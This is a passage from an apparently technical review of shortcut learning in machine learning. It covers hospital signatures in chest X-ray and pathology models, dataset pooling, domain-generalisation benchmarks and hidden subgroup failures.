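| Hospital's pneumonia rate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

The pooled network scored much higher on the merged test than at either hospital alone. This is possible because the AUC compares pairs of scans, one with pneumonia and one without, and a model can rank most of the merged pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the scans with pneumonia and the NIH about 80% of those without it, so in roughly 73% of pairs the scan with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH.

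Suppose a model always scored Mount Sinai's scans above the NIH's, and ranked scans within each hospital as well as the pooled network did. Its AUC on the merged test would be about 0.93, almost exactly what the pooled network achieved. The network trained on Mount Sinai alone reached 0.862 on the same test, perhaps partly because Mount Sinai's patients did look sicker. But adding the NIH data hardly changed the AUC within either hospital, so nearly all of the further gain came from comparing scans from different hospitals.

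Zech and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.931 on the merged test to 0.815 in Indiana. That comparison exaggerates the failure, because the Indiana test contains no pairs of scans from different hospitals. It is fairer to compare the Indiana score with the pooled network's scores within each of its training hospitals, 0.805 and 0.733, and the network did as well in Indiana as it did there. It also did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network, so pooling may well have improved the model even though it made the merged test score misleading. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia scans, so the estimates are imprecise.

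A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because many other parts of the scans also revealed it. In a sample of 100 NIH scans divided into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per scan were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

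The same problem can arise inside one hospital. A network could tell portable scans made on Mount Sinai's wards from those made in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Recording which hospital each image came from would not have revealed this, and the researchers noticed it only when they looked through the images afterwards.

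### Changing the gap on purpose

Hospitals differ in many ways besides their disease rates, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled version. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from Mount Sinai, half from the NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The "hospital alone" column is calculated from these rates.

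| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, merged test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The score on the merged test rose with the gap between the hospitals' pneumonia rates, whichever hospital had the higher rate. Neither the amount of data nor the overall disease rate can explain this, because both were the same in every set. Differences in labelling can't easily explain it either, since they were also present in the balanced set, where the network did about equally well on the merged test and the Indiana data.

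In Indiana, all four networks trained on unbalanced sets did worse than the one trained on a balanced set. This is the study's best sign that a prevalence gap harms the model itself as well as inflating its test score. The evidence is weaker than for the merged test because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The fall in the Indiana score is also harder to explain. If every Indiana scan looked equally like a Mount Sinai scan, the shortcut would raise the network's predictions for all of them together and leave their ranking unchanged. The shortcut must therefore have responded to differences among the Indiana scans, or have reduced what the network learned about pneumonia, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts.

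### Adding a second hospital

Zech and colleagues trained on only one pair of hospitals. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues used four public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest), each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. They trained networks to predict nine yes/no labels: seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding".

For every label, they started with one collection and added another, which gives 12 ordered pairs per label and 108 comparisons in total. They treated each collection as a hospital and tested the networks on both hospitals in the pair. They divided the test scans into four groups by hospital and label, and recorded accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three training runs.

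Adding the second hospital's scans to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). The comparisons should have favoured adding data, because a network trained on one hospital had to classify scans from an unfamiliar one, while a network trained on both had seen scans from each.

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to the correlation between hospital and disease that appears when data from hospitals with different disease rates are merged. A network using this correlation as a shortcut would predict disease more readily for scans from the hospital with the higher rate. This helps it classify diseased patients at that hospital and healthy patients at the other, whom the researchers call the *shortcut group*, but makes it more likely to misclassify the remaining patients, the *leftover group*, who are healthy at the higher-rate hospital or diseased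 at the other.

In 37 of the 47 harmed cases, accuracy rose for the shortcut group and fell for the leftover group. The way the cases were selected almost guaranteed the fall. They were chosen for a drop in worst-group accuracy, and in 44 of the 47 the pooled network's worst group belonged to the leftover group, so accuracy on that worst group must have fallen. The rise for the shortcut group is more informative, because a general loss of skill would not produce it.

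The harm might instead come from a general shift towards predicting "healthy", because adding a hospital with little disease lowers the overall disease rate. Adding the NIH collection, which had low rates of several diseases, did harm in 59% of comparisons, against 33% for MIMIC. For most diseases, the effect was also worse when the added hospital had a lower rate than the original one. But a general shift would help healthy patients and hurt diseased patients at both hospitals. The shortcut and leftover groups each contain healthy patients from one hospital and diseased patients from the other, so the shift alone would not explain why one group gains while the other loses.

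Median worst-group accuracy was low to begin with, at 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart, probably because networks often miss diseases that are rare in the training data. So some of the 108 comparisons are between two models that would both be useless in a clinic. Adding data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to rely on which hospital an image came from when the disease itself is hard to see.

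#### Dataset size and labels

To separate the benefit of having more scans from the effect of mixing hospitals, the researchers cut each merged dataset to the size of the original one. Adding the second hospital then did harm in 51% of comparisons instead of 43%, so the extra scans had been offsetting some of the harm. The second hospital still improved the result in the other 49%, presumably because it made the training data more like the test data.

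Differences in labelling are harder to rule out. If one hospital counts doubtful cases as pneumonia and another doesn't, two nearly identical scans can have different labels, and no single standard will fit both hospitals. Adding data could then lower accuracy at one hospital even if the network ignored irrelevant marks. Counting doubtful cases also raises the recorded disease rate, so it would produce some of the same association between disease rates and harm. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that labels may differ between the collections but did not test how much this matters.

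#### Eight pixels by eight

A network can use the shortcut only if the image reveals the hospital. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify the source from a square cut from the centre of each scan. Even with an 8-by-8-pixel square from a 224-by-224 image, a network could tell scans in MIMIC or CheXpert from scans in NIH or PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 73.0% for telling all four collections apart, compared with 25% for guessing.

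A patch that small shows hardly any anatomy, so the signal probably comes from the scanner or from how each collection's images were processed. Cropping out a scan's labels and borders would therefore not hide its source.

The researchers also applied simple linear classifiers to the internal activity of their disease-prediction networks. These classifiers could identify the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that the network had never seen, but were only 70–80% accurate at identifying the disease, which the networks had been trained to predict. The hospital was therefore highly available, in the sense used earlier. This does not show that the networks' predictions depended on the hospital, so the changes in group accuracy matter more.

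### Equalising disease rates

The between-environment term is zero when every hospital has the same disease rate, so one remedy is to make the rates equal. Compton and colleagues did this by removing scans without the disease from the hospital with the lower rate.

Balancing improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had done harm. But the balanced network did better than one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Over all 108 comparisons, adding a hospital did harm in 47 cases without balancing and in about 21 with it.

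The improvement supports the idea that unequal disease rates caused much of the harm. But removing healthy scans also raises the overall disease rate, which makes a network predict disease more often. That alone could raise accuracy on diseased patients, who probably formed most of the worst groups. Zech and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the overall rate at 5%.

Balancing can mean discarding most of a dataset. About 9.25% of CheXpert's scans show a collapsed lung, compared with 0.31% of PadChest's 100,000 scans, or about 310. Raising PadChest's rate to 9.25% means discarding all but about 3,400 of its scans. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons in which plain pooling had helped. When the researchers compared balanced and unbalanced datasets of equal size, balancing did harm in 16% of comparisons instead of 27%. Giving scans different weights would avoid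 discarding any, but the researchers did not try it.

Equal rates may not be enough, even when no data is lost. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result, by some of the same researchers, that balancing can fail when the hospital can't be identified perfectly from the image. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals contribute equal numbers of scans, and 20% of patients at each have a disease that always makes the lungs look hazy. Hospital A's scanner is sharp, so only diseased patients' lungs look hazy, while Hospital B's scanner makes everyone's lungs look hazy.

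Every patient with a hazy scan then has the disease at Hospital A, but only 20% do at Hospital B. A model that can't identify the hospital will predict a 33% chance of disease for every hazy scan, which is wrong at both. Hospital and disease are unrelated in the pool as a whole but strongly related among hazy scans, and the best single prediction for those scans depends on the share of scans from each hospital. A model that identified the hospital could give the right answer at both, but it might not predict well on scans from a third scanner.

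The experiments slightly support this explanation. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital was also hardest to identify from the networks trained to detect atelectasis (93% accuracy, against 99% for other labels). That is only one disease, so the connection could be a coincidence.

Balancing by hospital also leaves differences within hospitals untouched. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department would still have different pneumonia rates and different machines.

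### Choosing which hospital to add

Plain pooling improved worst-group accuracy in most of Compton and colleagues' comparisons, so the practical question is which data to add. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict which patients would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patient stays for training and 400 for testing.

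The effect of adding a hospital's data depended on where the researchers tested the model. With logistic regression, a simple linear method, adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at one hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at another by 0.01. A hospital's own data were not always the best to train on. At hospital 73, where only 1.9% of patients died, training on another hospital's data instead of its own raised the AUC by 0.06.

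To predict which data would help, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish patients from two hospitals. They treated the hospitals as far apart if the classifier could do this with confidence. Models trained at one hospital tended to work less well at hospitals that were farther away by this measure, though the correlation was modest (−0.30). Differences in patients' age, sex and race, or in death rates, had no significant correlation with how well the models worked.

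For hospital 199, a model trained on its own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding data from the three most distant ones lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of data from all the hospitals made no difference. Results for the worst-performing demographic group were erratic, probably because the groups were small. With data from the three closest hospitals added, accuracy on that group rose from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but fell from 75% to 50% at hospital 199.

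These results concern a somewhat different problem from the scanner mark. Shen and colleagues measured the AUC at one hospital at a time, so a model could not gain or lose by giving all of that hospital's patients a higher score. The harm they found more likely came from differences in how measurements such as blood pressure relate to survival, or in which measurements each hospital recorded. The harm also depended on the model. For hospital 443, a neural network improved slightly even when they added data from the three most distant hospitals.

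Shen and colleagues call the choice a dilemma because more examples can help while a less suitable mixture can hurt, and a developer rarely knows in advance which effect will be larger. The classifier is of some help, but a correlation of −0.30 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### One source for each label

The most extreme prevalence gap occurs when one source supplies all the diseased patients and another supplies all the healthy ones. Many early datasets for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays were like this, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) explain in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

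They built a similar dataset from 112,120 NIH scans taken before the pandemic and 408 Covid-19 scans from scientific publications and websites. Networks trained on it did well on new scans from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

In such data, every difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly. The within-environment covariance between each feature and the label is zero, even for genuine signs of Covid-19, because the label never varies within a source. Knowing the source of each scan doesn't help, because removing scans cannot equalise disease rates of 0% and 100%, and a method that removes all traces of the source would also remove the information about the label.

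To see which shortcuts the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between a Covid-19 scan and a healthy one. The networks' estimated odds of Covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy scan and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the Covid-19 scan. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that the editing itself was very unlikely to cause changes this large. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of a healthy scan, where they usually appeared in the Covid-19 images, also raised the odds. Each test used only one or two images, but together they show that the markers and shoulder position directly affected the networks' answers.

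The researchers considered other reasons for the poor results in Spain. Smaller networks and a simple linear classifier lost as much performance, so the size of the network did not explain the loss. The loss also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19. They checked this because the labels might have meant different things in the two sources. Published images tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish hospitals relied on laboratory tests, which can be positive in patients whose lungs look normal.

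Choosing more similar sources did not solve the problem. Networks trained on the Spanish scans, whose healthy and infected patients came from the same region, also did poorly on the American dataset. The healthy scans came from one hospital, while the Covid-19 scans came from several hospitals and a later period.

A test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts too. If men have Covid-19 more often than women in both places, a network could gain accuracy at both by recognising the patient's sex. It could use the angle of the X-ray similarly. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise both sex and X-ray angle at new hospitals, and concluded that genuine signs of Covid-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. That estimate is uncertain, since they did not measure how much these transferable shortcuts contributed.

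Better data collection can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to respond only to a chosen property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate Covid-19 scans from healthy ones, the property is a possible shortcut. Both properties were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists put together, but neither was a shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test covers only properties for which someone has built such a network.

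### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Many developers of medical AI now start from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained by someone else on a huge collection of images. The developer uses it to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and trains a small classifier on the result. Foundation models for pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, are often trained on millions of images. Researchers have found that their representations usually still reflect which hospital an image came from, despite the variety of the training images.

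*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong et al., 2025) tested 20 such models on tissue from 34 medical centres. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, a classifier could identify the medical centre from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy. In some models, the representations of images from the same centre were more alike than those of images showing the same kind of tissue.

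This can affect diagnoses. In one case BIFOLD describes, a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

Researchers measure the problem with a *robustness index*, which compares how strongly biological features and the medical centre determine which images have similar representations (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). In an early version of the index, a value above one meant that biology had the stronger influence. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reported that only one model, Virchow2, had scored above one.

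The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a model that encodes which hospital an image came from may not rely on that information. To test whether a classifier relies on it, researchers have to change the correlation between hospital and disease.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* with six pathology models and four cancer classification tasks, each with slides from two medical centres. They varied the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training slides from zero to one, without changing the number of slides. At a correlation of one, each centre supplied a single diagnosis, as in the Covid-19 data. Centre and diagnosis were always uncorrelated in the test slides, so a classifier could not gain by recognising the centre.

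Accuracy generally fell as the training correlation rose, so the hospital signature affected predictions, though the size of the effect varied widely. The table gives accuracy averaged over the whole range of correlations, for three of the models and one way of combining the parts of a slide. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | CONCH | KEEP | KAIKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tumour, benign or malignant | 88.4% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
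| Cancer in lymph nodes | 79.1% | 54.8% | 61.6% |
| Type of breast cancer | 88.8% | 85.7% | 61.7% |
| Type of lung cancer | 83.8% | 83.4% | 63.0% |

CONCH and KEEP learned from images paired with text, while the other four models in the study learned from images alone. Carretero and colleagues found that the hospital had less influence on these two models' representations, and suggest that learning from text may help. But KEEP did worse than KAIKO on lymph nodes, and two models are a small sample. This kind of average also can't distinguish a model that relies on the hospital from one that is bad at the task.

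They then tried a standard correction called ComBat, which estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the numbers in a representation and reverses this. It lowered average accuracy in 34 of 48 combinations of model, task and classifier, and raised it in 14. One likely reason is that when most of the cancers come from one centre, the centres differ partly because cancer differs from healthy tissue, and the correction can remove that difference too.

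Other methods look more promising. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small network trained to prevent a second network from identifying the hospital. For one foundation model, the review reports that the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the information about the hospital was evidently not needed for the diagnosis. Kömen and colleagues found that corrections applied after training considerably reduced the risk of errors caused by the hospital, but did not eliminate it.

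The risk also depends on the task. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compared ten pathology models on data from several centres and scanners. The models remained accurate on new sources when deciding whether a slide contained a tumour, but did clearly worse on new sources when distinguishing several types of tissue in small patches. A test that mixed the sources did not show this drop.

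## Surveys of many models: what pooled test scores conceal

In most of the comparisons in two large surveys, models that did better on familiar data (data like their training data) also did better on new data, and pooled training did as well as methods designed to resist spurious signals. If shortcuts were common, some of the best models on familiar data should be among the worst on new data, but the surveys found little sign of this.

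### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large image networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution. They then plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% covers about ten times the distance of one from 58% to 59%.

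On this scale, the models usually lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that the line explains.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
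| Camera-trap pictures, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap pictures, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy was often lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount. In tests with CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating accuracy on the old data to accuracy on the new data. A developer could therefore expect to improve a model's results on new data by improving them on the old.

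The best fits in the table are for test sets that closely imitate the original, where objects probably appear on much the same backgrounds. The fit was weaker for new cameras, and it broke down for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this spread. These exceptions include the kinds of data where the problems described in earlier sections were clearest.

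### The DomainBed comparison

*Domain generalisation* means training a model on several environments so that it does well in one it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that inconsistent experiments had made progress in the field hard to judge. Some researchers had not explained how they chose their settings, and might have used the test data to do so.

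DomainBed is a shared test with seven image datasets. The study that introduced it compared pooled training with eight methods that use environment labels, including IRM and the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues. Each run held back one environment for testing and trained on the others. The study tried each method with 20 random combinations of settings and three rules for choosing among them. The whole process was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks.

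They concluded that carefully implemented pooled training performed as well as the best methods available. On four datasets, its average accuracy was also higher than the best results they found in earlier papers.

| Dataset | Environments | Best earlier result | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Six angles of rotation | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 84.5% | 85.7% |
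| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The results in this table aren't directly comparable, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used a smaller network. The new runs are better evidence because all nine methods used the same networks and the same hyperparameter search.

Later results are similar, though some methods now have a small lead. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracy on four of these datasets, using the same network for each method. Pooled training scored 59.8%, IRM 52.2% and the best method, SAGM, 61.9%. Pooled training with a small vision transformer instead also reached 61.9%. But the transformer scored only 42.0% on the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, where the original network scored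 47.2%, so its higher average came from the other datasets.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of about two to four points on three datasets for a method that leaves a pretrained network unchanged and trains only what comes after it. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on PACS photographs, their method scored 95.0% and pooled training scored 95.1%. They note that the pretrained network had already seen similar photographs, which left little room for improvement. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) still describes the field much as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, and adds that modern training practices have made pooled training a stronger baseline.

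Pretraining also makes these scores harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes the standard protocol for not accounting for pretrained weights, even though the test environment is supposed to be unseen. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the possibility that recent improvements in scores come from stronger pretraining rather than better methods.

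### When a test can reveal a shortcut

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Colored MNIST differs from their other six datasets because its environments change the relation between image and label. In the others, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label an image should have.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this kind of difference to object to both surveys in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most benchmarks lack the changes that would make spurious signals harmful, and so cannot show whether models rely on those signals. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states that for a test to be useful, the spurious correlation must either reverse between the training and test data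 or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

The Colored MNIST percentages show why a small change isn't enough. In the training pool, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. Suppose each model follows colour on a fraction k of the images, chosen at random, and shape on the rest. Its accuracy is then 75 + 10k per cent on the pool and 75 + (q − 75)k per cent in a test environment where colour is right q per cent of the time.

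| | Shape only (k = 0) | Half and half (k = 0.5) | Colour only (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pool | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Test, colour right 80% of the time | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Test, colour right 75% of the time | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Test, colour right 60% of the time | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Test, colour right 10% of the time | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

In the second row, colour is less strongly linked to the label, but the model that uses only colour still has the highest accuracy. A plot of these models would show accuracy on the line, with the models that rely most on colour at the top. The trend slopes downwards only when colour becomes less reliable than shape.

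Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their condition holds, so a benchmark that shows it is *misspecified* for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They found that most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS fail by this criterion. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between accuracy on familiar and new data for some of the standard test sets. The correlations are 0.81 for PACS, 0.95 for VLCS, 0.89 for the camera traps and 0.98 for online comments, so all four fail.

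Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case that such benchmarks would miss. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model can learn to detect the tube, and will then miss undiagnosed patients. A good test set would consist of X-rays taken before treatment. Salaudeen and colleagues also suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without researchers intervening.

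Other work supports the condition. Much as in the earlier regression example, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) found that a linear model using all features beat one using only the causal feature, except when the relation between the other features and the outcome reversed. The paper adds that this relation hardly changed in the datasets used in earlier work that found no advantage for causal predictors. *OoD-Bench* (2022) divided benchmarks into two groups, each dominated by a different kind of shift, and found that methods that did well on one group had limitations on the other.

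*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines the shift in the two-hospital example, where the relation between source and label changes. The researchers varied this relation in the test data while keeping the trained models fixed. Worst-group accuracy depended largely on the size of the change, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97. Worst-group accuracy on data like the training data poorly predicted worst-group accuracy after the change, though the researchers compared only five training runs with different random seeds.

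This reply to the surveys risks being circular. If researchers accept only benchmarks on which ordinary training fails, no benchmark can show that ordinary training is safe. Researchers can use this condition to identify tests that can detect a shortcut, but not to estimate how often the changes in those tests happen after a model is released.

### Negative and curved relations

Accuracy on the line can also fail because of label errors. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with *nuisance features*, which carry no information about the label, can make the relation negative. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on new data under these conditions. The likely mechanism is memorisation, as in the task of Puli and colleagues, but here the classifier memorises wrong labels, which reduces its accuracy when the nuisance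 features change.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, first found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance were inversely related on Camelyon17. They then tested five more datasets and found an inverse pattern, to varying degrees, in four, including Waterbirds.

For some changes in the mixture of groups, a curve describes the relation better than a straight line. When Teney and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recognise toxic comments, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy both rose and then fell, but they peaked at different points in training. In old yearbook portraits, accuracy on familiar and new periods mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. A straight line fitted to all the models could miss that trade-off, which matters because developers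 usually choose among the most accurate ones.

Teney and colleagues argue that researchers have treated accuracy on the line as a safe assumption and used it to choose models, sometimes with no later chance to check it. They do not claim that inverse relations are typical.

### Test sets are pooled too

Salaudeen and colleagues' second reply is that a test set can hide a failure, just as a training set can. Even when all the test examples come from one new hospital, they may include several kinds of patient, and average accuracy can rise while accuracy on one kind falls.

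Consider a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pictures. In 700 of them the background suits the animal, and in 300 it is misleading.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | 700 ordinary pictures | 300 misleading pictures | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 67.0% |
| B | 85% | 78% | 55% | 71.1% |
| C | 90% | 86% | 50% | 75.2% |
| D | 95% | 94% | 45% | 79.3% |

For every five points gained on familiar data, models gain eight points on the ordinary pictures and lose five on the misleading ones. The overall score keeps rising as long as fewer than 8/13 of the pictures, or about 62%, are misleading. It could therefore rise even if scores were falling on most of the test set.

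Here the two subsets are known in advance. *OODSelect*, the method in the second paper, searches for them when they are not:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the training environments, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from those environments.
2. Run every model on the new test set and record, for each example, which models classify it correctly.
3. Choose a subset size, and give every example a weight between 0 and 1 that represents whether it belongs to the subset.
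4. Compute each model's accuracy on the weighted examples, and the correlation between this and its accuracy on familiar data.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation as negative as possible, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen size.
6. Repeat this for other sizes.

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset they found for each test set. The fifth column is for a subset of the same size made up of the examples that models most often got wrong.

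| Test set | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset (correlation) | Hardest examples, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 77% (−0.46) | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 47% (−0.96) | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 27% (−0.54) | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 41% (−0.62) | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 30% (−0.33) | −0.23 |
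| Camera traps | 6,122 | 0.89 | 25% (−0.40) | −0.22 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 6% (−0.30) | 0.19 |

Only the chest X-rays have a reversed subset larger than half the test set. For online comments, the largest reversed subset may exceed 47% of the test set, because the next reported size is 95%, where the correlation is positive again.

### Could the search find such subsets by chance?

A search through tens of thousands of examples could probably find a subset on which any given set of models shows a negative trend. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations in the table. A negative trend that depended only on quirks of the first group should not appear in the last. Random selection doesn't explain the trend either, since large random subsets had nearly the same positive correlation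 as the full test set.

The held-out models learned from the same training data and often had similar designs, so they were not fully independent. The researchers also ran the search on some families of networks and tested the result on others. They report that the reversal weakened but remained, and they show this for the chest X-rays.

A few unusual models can dominate an ordinary correlation. Rank correlation is less sensitive to them because it depends only on the order of the models. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions are unchanged when they use it, but their figures support this for only some of the datasets. The rank correlation on the largest subset is +0.28 for hospital 5 and +0.35 for PACS. If both correlations must be −0.3 or lower, the largest subset shrinks from 41% to 10% for hospital 5 and from 250 pictures to 20 for PACS. The results for chest X-rays, online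 comments, VLCS and camera traps don't change.

Comparing the selected examples with the hardest ones groups the datasets differently. For chest X-rays, online comments and hospital 4, the correlation is strongly positive on the hardest examples but negative on the selected ones, so the search clearly found something other than difficulty. For VLCS and the camera traps, the two correlations are close enough that sampling error could explain the difference.

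#### What the subsets contain

Real subsets could still have a cause other than spurious correlations, such as wrong labels. Better models, including held-out ones, will disagree with a wrong label more often, so a collection of mislabelled scans would pass the main check. The comparison with hard examples doesn't fully rule this out, because mislabelled scans should be among the hardest, and the 7,500 hardest X-rays do have a correlation of −0.44.

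Another result in the paper is mild evidence against this explanation. Vision-language models not trained specifically on these tasks showed positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels caused the reversal, the better vision-language models should also have done worse on these examples. But Salaudeen and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight, since such models may have seen the public datasets during training.

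They also looked for recognisable content in the subsets. The selected X-rays had nearly the same share of patients with no finding as the full test set (38% and 39%), so the reversal doesn't come from selecting mostly healthy or mostly ill patients. A category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was more common in the selected X-rays (68% compared with 61%). The two sets also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. But with so many scans, even small differences are statistically significant, and none of these shows which signal the models wrongly relied on. For ordinary photographs, automatically generated descriptions such as "extreme weather conditions" were too inconsistent to identify the signal.

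Although the researchers searched for each subset separately, subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict. This shows that the search tends to find the same examples, but it would also do so if those examples were mislabeled.

#### How large is the problem?

The size of a reversed subset can greatly exaggerate the number of examples affected, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, regardless of how far. In the hypothetical test set, suppose all four models classify the same 400 ordinary pictures correctly. Adding those to the 300 misleading pictures gives a subset of 700, on which accuracy falls from 83% for model A to 76% for model D. The correlation is still −1, so the reversed subset makes up 70% of the test set, although only 30% of the pictures are misleading. Likewise, the 77% for chest X-rays could include many scans on which the models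 hardly differ.

Some public descriptions therefore overstate the result. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. On the largest X-ray subset, where the correlation is −0.46, accuracy on familiar data explains only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy between models. The model that does best on familiar data is likely to be below average on this subset, but it need not be the worst, and it may still be right about most of the patients.

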